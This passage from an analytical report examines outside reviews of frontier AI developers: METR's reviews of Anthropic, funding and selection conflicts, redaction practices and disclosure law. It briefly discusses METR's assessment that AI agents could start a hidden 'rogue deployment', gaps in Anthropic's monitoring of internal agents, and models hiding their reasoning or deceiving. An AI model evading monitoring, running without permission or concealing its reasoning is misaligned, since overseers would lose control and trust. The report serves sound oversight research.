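| Automated research, May 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Automated research, November 2026 | 1 | – | 0, with one in doubt |

That makes at least four errors of presentation and at least 13 weak inferences. METR did not call any conclusion about catastrophic risk wrong. The conclusion in doubt is about whether the July models had crossed the early warning threshold. The October review would add to the weak inferences, since it questioned the misalignment chapter's method but accepted the result.

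For an ordinary reader, the errors of presentation may be worse than the weak inferences, although the totals make them look like the smaller problem. The totals count a stray remark about jailbreaks in the pilot report the same as the understated acceleration in August. A careful reader can notice a weak inference in a public document, but only someone with access to the private material could have found the missing survey answer or the figure of 1.97.

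Both of those errors made the situation look better than it was, and so did Anthropic's first answer about training pressure. If errors were equally likely to be reassuring or alarming, all three would be reassuring one time in eight, so this could easily be chance. METR may also have looked harder for reassuring errors than for alarming ones. But a conflict of interest or confirmation bias would tend to produce the same pattern, and these three cases are not enough to separate those two explanations.

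### How far the evidence goes

All five reviews are by METR and concern Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have required an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic was unusually willing to be reviewed, and a company that invites criticism may also write more careful reports, in which case METR would find more wrong with other developers' reports. Other reviewers might also disagree with METR's verdicts, especially if they don't share its view of which dangers matter most.

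METR's influence is also hard to isolate. Anthropic's own staff reviewed the pilot report at the same time, and Anthropic published their comments alongside METR's. Nobody has compared similar reports with and without an outside reviewer. The best evidence that METR had an effect is therefore the exchange about training pressure, because METR describes both the question it asked and the correction that followed.

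The closest comparison is a part of the February report that none of METR's five reviews covered. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. This is the only case in which Anthropic changed a published risk rating because the original was wrong, and it appears to have found the mistake without METR. A reviewer might have found it sooner, but only if someone had thought to ask for the classifier's records.

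## Who pays, selects and can stop the reviewer

METR takes no money from the developers it reviews, but it can't see their unreleased models or internal records without their permission. A developer may also choose its reviewer, approve the reviewer's staff, limit the scope of the work, end it early, or refuse to invite the reviewer back. Any of these powers can change what the public learns, even when everyone involved is honest.

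*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. In the lowest grade, a company reviews itself. In the next, a second team under the same management does the review. In the one after that, the company pays a separate organisation, as it does with most outside auditors of algorithms. In the highest grade, someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. METR is hard to place on this scale because donors pay it but its access depends on the developers' consent.

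### How control can bend a finding

The standard example of money influencing a reviewer is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and when signs of fraud appeared, it looked away rather than risk upsetting a valuable client (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. Accenture could lose more than the evaluation work if it offends Anthropic, though this doesn't show that it will be lenient.

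Brundage and colleagues want audit firms not to depend on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor with no other business would need ten clients paying equal fees to keep each at 10%. There are so few leading developers that the limit may have to be higher.

A developer that can choose its reviewer can get a favourable result without corrupting anyone. Suppose that five honest reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a particular problem, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them would miss it is

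$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

A developer can't know in advance which reviewer that is, but it can read reviewers' past reports and guess. Bond sellers could shop for ratings this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that AI audits could repeat the mistake.

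A review can be accurate and still useless if its scope is too narrow. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* notes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A short deadline also narrows the scope. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI to test the Astra model in five business days before its release, although according to the AEF-1 standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four days. It disclosed all this, so readers can at least give its results less weight.

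Dependence on future access is harder to disclose, because it affects what a reviewer decides not to write. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and does not name the evaluators, but NPR reports that METR disclosed a similar pressure. METR said its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with the companies.

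Personal ties can have the same effect. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded assessments to make this worse. He says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that reviewers who get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. The deep access that reviewers need makes such ties more likely. Rotating reviewers would reduce the problem, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems again.

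Reviewers who leave much of their reading to AI systems may also depend on the developer's technology. *Who Audits Whom* points out that an auditor using the same underlying model as the company is likely to share its blind spots. If the company misses a fault with probability *p*, the reviewer misses it with the same probability, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

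$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If *p* is 10%, this is 1% when the misses are independent and 5.5% when their correlation is 0.5. These numbers are invented. The problem would remain even if the reviewer had no financial or personal ties to the company.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such arrangements matter comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to both the plant and the regulator. Safeguards included a rule that an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for false reporting.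 But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced back-checks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

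Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one pollutant, fine particles from boilers, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, when the back-checks showed that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones.

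The study's figures also show how much more a clean report was worth. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, the share of "compliant" readings that were correct rose from about 66% to 92%:

$$\frac{0.557}{0.557 + 0.288} \approx 66\%, \qquad \frac{0.615}{0.615 + 0.054} \approx 92\%$$

In each fraction, the numerator is the share of readings that the back-checks found within the limit, and the second number in the denominator is the share that auditors falsely passed.

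About six months after the last audits, actual pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. More accurate reports mattered most where the regulator was ready to act on them. The estimate for emissions is less secure than the one for reporting. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

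The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

### How far it transfers to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, though they believe the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. The experiment is good evidence that the same auditor will report differently under different incentives, but it is less useful for predicting how much AI reviews would improve. Some of Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing readings, and there is no comparable evidence about AI reviewers. METR depends on developers for access rather than fees, and the experiment did not test the effect of depending on access.

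The new rules relied on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI. Plants had to use the auditor they were assigned, whereas an AI developer can usually refuse a reviewer. There were 42 audit firms in the first year, and any of them could measure a chimney's emissions. AI reviewers are fewer and more specialised, and they need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for longer than a year.

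Back-checks are the easiest part to copy, but only for findings that can be tested again. A second organisation could repeat a random fifth of a reviewer's tests on the same version of a model, and a funder could pay a bonus if the results agreed. But nobody can retest a judgement that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low", and a bonus for agreeing with another reviewer's judgement might just teach reviewers to agree.

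### METR's report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down.

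METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could use, but had no right to approve the public report. This improved on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit certain reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to correct details or add information.

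Any of the companies could also leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned the redactions publicly only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR writes that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

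METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. It states that no redacted information was important to them, apart from exceptions noted in the report, and it describes the claims it left out as weak and marginal. It could also draw on its own tests of the companies' internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, adds that deep access and broad analysis let it set limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

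These are good reasons to trust the main conclusion, which is unflattering to the companies anyway, but weaker reasons to trust the report's overall impression. METR does not say whether it also left out flattering claims that were equally weak. If it kept those, the companies would look better than the evidence justified, even though every sentence was true. The report also avoids comparisons, so it gives little help to a reader who wants to know which of the four companies has the worst safeguards.

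The right to leave silently could have a larger effect. Suppose ten companies join a review and two have serious problems. If one of the two leaves, only one of the remaining nine has serious problems, and the industry looks safer than it is. All four named companies stayed to the end of METR's pilot, but readers can't tell whether another company started and left. Publishing the list of participants at the start would be a simple remedy, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

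METR disclosed all these limits itself, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must show the assessor and the public.

### Who could pay instead

AI reviewers currently live mostly on donations and payments from developers. The table compares these with two alternatives.

| Source of money | Example | Whom the reviewer may want to please |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR, which raised $71 million in six months | Donors |
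| Developer fees | Common in the field, often alongside donations | The developer, especially if it also chooses the reviewer |
| Levy or pooled fund | A proposal by Siegel-Singh, which Anthropic also supports | Whoever runs the fund |
| Government budget | UK AI Security Institute, £66 million a year | Ministers |

The figure for METR comes from *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, a report on the organisation by the Argentine outlet El Destape. METR also refuses donations from the developers' employees. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Donors can also influence a reviewer without asking for anything, because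 an organisation that depends on them has a reason to make its work seem important. In its progress report to funders, METR called its own four-company study, perhaps correctly, the "most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development to date.

Under a levy, every developer would pay into a fund and someone else would distribute the money. Siegel-Singh would have governments contribute too. The central pool in Gujarat was similar, but the researchers raised that money for the study and did not test a levy on the plants. Industry has also organised its own inspections. After a brewery boiler exploded in Germany in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the first of the TÜV safety inspection bodies. Brundage and colleagues mention other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that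 use AI in high-stakes work, and call for progress on alternatives to developer fees by the end of 2026. Many of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such reviews, so they have an interest in how the field is funded.

A levy removes a reviewer's incentive to please a developer only if that developer can't choose who receives the money. It also wouldn't give reviewers access: METR doesn't take fees from developers, but it still has to consider whether they will let it back in. Government reviewers could have a legal right of access, but they would need political support to use it against a company that the government wanted to help.

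### Approval of staff and cooling-off periods

Transluce and its staff accept no payment for their pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who will work on site, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

Security screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it makes less sense for OpenAI to judge conflicts of interest. Readers worry mainly that a reviewer may be too friendly to OpenAI, whereas OpenAI has more reason to object to someone with ties to a competitor or a critic. Transluce might also avoid proposing people it expected OpenAI to refuse, so the clause could affect the review even if OpenAI rejected no one. Transluce could report how many people OpenAI turned down, without naming them, as it has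 promised to do for refused requests for access.

A cooling-off period temporarily bars someone who leaves a developer from reviewing it, or someone who reviews a developer from taking a job there. Brundage and colleagues recommend both kinds, and want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit. Former employees can find the share rule difficult to meet, because shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors under an independent lead auditor. The lead auditor might then be only a front for the subcontractor. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings partly guards against this, and has improved results in financial auditing.

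### Knowing enough to review

Strict independence rules could leave only reviewers who know too little. Robin Bloomfield, who helped review DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that reviewers need expertise and "that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with those of the people they review. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there. She said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests of AI models. She also said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and felt she could push for safety more effectively from outside.

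Barnes's career suggests that former employees aren't necessarily loyal to their old company. Some left because they disagreed with it, and they know where to look for problems. But reviewers who still own shares in the company or hope to be hired by it remain a concern. A ban on taking a job at a company soon after reviewing it would deal with those hoping to be hired, and would lose less expertise than a ban on former employees. Some people might still decline to become reviewers if the ban closed off their best-paid next job.

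### A few small organisations

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in outside safety evaluations of advanced AI probably had only a few hundred full-time employees in total. They put METR at about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute reported over 100 technical staff. METR had 20 employees when TIME profiled it in 2024, and it has hired more since the January 2026 estimate. If Apollo is still about the same size, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are at least 30% of its staff.

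When so few organisations review the whole industry, a blind spot at one of them can affect the assessments of several developers. A reviewer that loses access or makes a serious mistake is also hard to replace. One advantage of a small market is that a well-known reviewer has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues note that reputation alone has not kept reports reliable even in very concentrated American markets.

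According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging developers to give several reviewers the same access as their own safety employees. Having several reviewers would make it harder for one lenient or mistaken reviewer to decide what the public hears, but would require many more people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that nobody on it understands. Few reviewers could meet that standard for even one leading developer.

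Money alone won't quickly fix the shortage of independent reviewers, because many of the qualified people work for the developers. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also do some of the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional services firms work with specialist evaluators. Such firms could supply many more people, but they are more likely to have other business with the developer, as Accenture has with Anthropic.

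## What may be kept confidential

An independent reviewer with deep access may still be unable to publish what it finds. In autumn 2026 METR sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Before the public version appeared on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Anthropic replied that publishing the evidence would have helped other developers go faster. Both statements can be true, so it matters what kind of information a developer is protecting and what readers lose without it.

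### Grounds for secrecy

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as an efficient way to train a model. A developer that expected reviewers to reveal its trade secrets would probably stop inviting them. But this information can also be relevant to a model's risks. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap was a key sticking point between evaluators and AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

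Developers may also withhold a method because disclosing it would speed up AI research elsewhere. This reason often applies to the same passages as trade secrecy, but a leaked trade secret loses the developer money, whereas a leak that speeds up AI research could harm everyone if faster research is dangerous. The difference is clearest for safety methods. A better way of monitoring AI agents might be a valuable trade secret, but rivals who copied it would probably become safer, so its owner could not cite the danger of speeding them up as a reason to withhold it.

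The strongest reason to keep information confidential is that it would help attackers. When METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, a full description would have shown an attacker how to avoid detection. This reason often no longer applies once the developer fixes the problem, and it rarely justifies hiding that the problem existed or how serious it was. But some information, such as a working procedure for making a pathogen, stays dangerous indefinitely.

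Personal data is usually easier to deal with. Some of the records METR saw at Anthropic attributed research progress to specific employees, according to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes. A company can remove the names, and readers lose little because they mainly need the totals.

Embarrassment is not a legitimate ground for keeping a finding confidential. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control so that developers can't remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. But an embarrassing fact is often also a trade secret or a security weakness, and the developer can cite whichever ground sounds best. One useful check is whether the developer would have withheld the same kind of fact if it had been flattering. For example, a company that advertises an unreleased model's good test scores has a poor case for withholding the bad ones.

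### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

The data included test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power, records of how efficient training had become, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject, met METR's staff often and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. METR got most of what it asked for, but Anthropic withheld some relevant information that it considered too sensitive and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews.

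METR's main measurement used an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

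METR's judgement is less certain than the measurement because the index could be misleading. As Infobae notes, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The measurement would also have been lower without private data. METR's figure was higher than the factor of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models.

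METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but was very uncertain about this figure. If the pace has doubled and the 80% refers to the extra progress, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The table shows roughly what Anthropic let the public see and what it kept confidential. METR published its own table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

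| Question | What the public can read | What Anthropic kept back |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The estimates and intervals; some results for unreleased models, under codenames | More detailed estimates |
| Why has progress accelerated? | METR's judgement that AI caused most of it and training compute did not; staff surveys | Exactly what is driving the speed-up |
| Will something slow it down? | METR's conclusion that it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck within 12 months | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
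| What did METR see? | A summary list | A detailed description of the data |

The information about unreleased models is fairly specific even when it uses codenames. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

### What readers lost

The redactions left readers with some of the weakest evidence. In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. Suppose that a fraction *f* of all the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest does not change. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

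$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

This is about 2 if *f* is 55% and about 5.7 if *f* is 90%. So even if every employee answered accurately, the polls would be compatible with either a doubling or a much larger increase. Readers need the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed to tell which is right.

METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. This strengthens the case for publication, because readers who cannot see ambiguous evidence must trust the reviewer's interpretation as well as the reviewer's honesty. Other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

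The public version still had enough detail for outsiders to challenge it. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold, though she had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report. The published estimates of pace were precise enough for her to compare with the threshold, but she relied mostly on her colleagues' judgement about whether AI had caused the acceleration, as any outsider would.

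### Anthropic's defence

METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety framework, wrote in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive. He wrote that it would also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He called this a trade-off and said he thought the company had made the right call, but that it was still weighing the pros and cons.

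The argument about a roadmap is good but limited. Someone who believes that AI research is accelerating dangerously has reason not to publish instructions for it, and METR's findings make that belief more plausible. The argument is strongest for specific methods. It is weaker for a conclusion such as how likely the trend is to continue, which a rival can't easily use to build a better model, and weaker still for anything rivals already know. METR has worked inside other developers, so it might be able to tell when a supposed secret is common knowledge, but it could hardly say so publicly without revealing what it had seen there.

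McCandlish also acknowledged the commercial motive. A single redaction can protect both the public and Anthropic's profits, and outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could not overrule it. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence.

The best practical argument for such a broad right is that it may have made the assessment possible. Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access" to internal data, and a company that could not control publication might have shown much less. Thezvi wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. The argument is reasonable for a first assessment but less convincing for a permanent arrangement, because a developer could use it to justify almost any restriction.

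### Narrow redaction rights

As a compromise, the parties can list in advance what the developer may remove. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information and leaving the evaluator in control of everything else. Anthropic agreed to a similar arrangement in October 2026 for METR's continuing work inside the company, which is separate from the acceleration assessment. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact.

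It is unclear whether Anthropic could have made the November redactions under these terms. The causes of faster research are not customer data or legal advice, and only some of them would be details of architecture. But the terms list these categories only as examples, and even if the list were complete, people could still disagree about what counts as "architecture".

A narrow right to redact can lead a developer to show the reviewer less. The October terms also deny METR access to all three kinds of information, so Anthropic should rarely need to redact them. A developer that loses control over publication can regain some of it by restricting access, and readers who see few redactions may then wrongly conclude that little is missing.

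### Materiality statements

A materiality statement is a reviewer's public statement of whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions. METR made one about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked about the redactions, Lucas Sato of METR listed them: details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He repeated METR's statement that none of them had affected its conclusions or tone. This was useful because readers learned what kinds of material were missing as well as whether METR thought the omissions mattered.

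In November 2026, METR had to state the opposite about Anthropic. Such a statement warns readers, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

A statement about redactions also covers only what the developer removed from a finished document, not evidence it may have left out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, noted that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It had done a fuller check of the 2025 pilot sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately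 marked.

Materiality is also a matter of degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the published evidence would leave a reviewer 60% confident in a conclusion and all the evidence makes it 90% confident. The hidden evidence has multiplied the odds by

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.6/0.4} = 6$$

If the published evidence alone would have justified 85%, the factor is only about 1.6. A reviewer might call the redactions material in both cases, but readers have to take far more on trust in the first. Publishing both percentages would show readers how much they are taking on trust, and would usually reveal little about the secret. METR came close to doing this in its May 2026 review, when it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

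### Attestation

An attestation is a developer's formal confirmation of a fact that the reviewer could not establish alone. OpenAI gave attestations in the checklist for GPT-5, and METR reported that the answers made it more confident that the test results and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. Attestation protects secrets well because a developer can confirm such facts without handing over its training records.

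Attestation fails if an answer is wrong, even by honest mistake. Anthropic made such a mistake in its first answer about training pressure in the pilot review, and it would probably have gone uncorrected if METR had not asked for details. Attestation therefore works better when the reviewer can ask follow-up questions and check a sample of the answers against records, and when a named executive is responsible for their accuracy.

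The exact wording of an assurance also matters. "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a stronger assurance than "we are not aware of having done so", which could be true even if nobody had checked. METR redacted some of the specific language of the GPT-5 checklist, so readers know that the answers reassured METR but can't fully judge how much the answers should reassure them.

### Showing the evidence to someone else

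A developer that won't publish its evidence can show it to more people in private. Transluce will give the complete, unredacted findings of its OpenAI pilot to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A committee like this can press management to act on a finding that would be dangerous to publish. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review, and the public may never learn what it read or, if it did nothing, why. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer publish which of the evaluator's recommendations it will adopt and then report on its progress.

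In a secure reading room, selected outsiders can read the full report under supervision without taking copies. Independent academics could then state publicly whether the evidence supported the reviewer's conclusion. The obvious weaknesses are that someone has to choose the readers, and that an afternoon is too short to assess much of a report that took 11 weeks to prepare. The right people may also not use the room, as happened with the computer terminal that held the Nimrod's safety case.

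Filing evidence confidentially with a regulator gives it to someone who may have the power to act on it. Thezvi wants the US Congress to see METR's full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A legislature is poorly suited to keeping material secret for long, but it can require answers that METR could only request. A specialist regulator would probably protect the material better, but it would still need staff who can understand the evidence and the will to use it. The public could also easily assume that someone had read a report because it had been filed.

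A second reviewer with the same access is the best remedy for ambiguous evidence like Anthropic's. If a second team had independently reached about the same estimate, readers would depend less on METR's judgement. If it had disagreed, readers could have learned from the size of the disagreement without seeing any secrets. The second team should reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's, since it might otherwise defer to it. A second review would require the developer to trust more people with its secrets and spend more staff time. It would also be less reassuring if the developer chose both teams or if both relied on the same two employees to explain the data.

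### Publication clauses

NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. The resulting terms differ considerably between reviewers, even those reviewing the same company.

| Arrangement | Who controls publication | What the developer can keep out | What the reviewer can say about it |
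|---|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's highest tier (METR) | METR; Anthropic can't veto findings | Narrowly defined categories | METR can publicly question redactions without revealing their content |
| Anthropic's middle tier | The evaluator | Redactions, subject to public challenge | The evaluator can challenge them publicly |
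| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic must approve | Potentially the whole report | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Results from internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The lowest tier gives the least assurance, because readers might not know a report existed if Anthropic refused to approve it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. A gradual start makes sense for sensitive biological information, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic while the decision is pending.

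OpenAI's clause on redactions is broader than Anthropic's in the highest tier, since "other non-public information" could include almost anything Transluce learns on site. But the agreement lets Transluce take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the board committee. Transluce also has editorial control, so OpenAI can't rewrite its conclusions.

The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is more damaging than the clause on redactions. Transluce will examine at least one such model but will publish results only about released models. Suppose it finds deception in the internal model and none in the released ones. The board committee would learn of the deception, but the public report could be accurate and still contain only the good results. Transluce does not say whether it could publish the withheld results if OpenAI later released the model.

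OpenAI has an understandable interest in not revealing products before launch, but METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a ban on doing so can hide. Thezvi argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could explain the trend as a single jump followed by ordinary progress, and that the unreleased models rule this out. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published that evidence. Anthropic instead used codenames to protect its unreleased models, which preserved more of the finding.

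### Redaction rules in law

The law mainly governs what developers remove from their own documents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. The developer decides what to redact, but may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

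Protecting a developer's reputation is not on this list, so hiding a bad result only for that reason would break the rule. Proving a violation would be difficult, because the developer applies the rule itself and does not automatically have to file the unredacted version with the state. But the developer must keep that version, and investigators who later obtained it could compare it with the public justification. A developer that expects this has a reason to be careful.

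Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) give the regulator more than they publish. They publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They decide what to leave out of these summaries, and may omit material to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full model report, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove. Developers also keep supporting records that the office can request. Unlike California's law, the code does not require them to explain each redaction to the public, so European readers may know less about what is missing, although the regulator should know more.

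Article 78 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information they receive, including trade secrets and source code, except in cases covered by EU trade secrets law, such as disclosing wrongdoing in the public interest. It does not give developers a right to redact. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for their work, and must delete them once they no longer need them. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but deletion means the regulator's copy may not be available years later, whereas California relies on the developer to keep one.

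METR wrote its acceleration report under an agreement with Anthropic that determined what Anthropic could remove, so none of these rules would have decided the dispute over the report.

### When secrecy defeats an assessment

Whether a redaction matters depends on which conclusion readers want to check. The assessment loses its public value for that conclusion if the conclusion would change were the withheld fact different, and readers have neither an adequate summary of the fact nor a trustworthy independent check on it.

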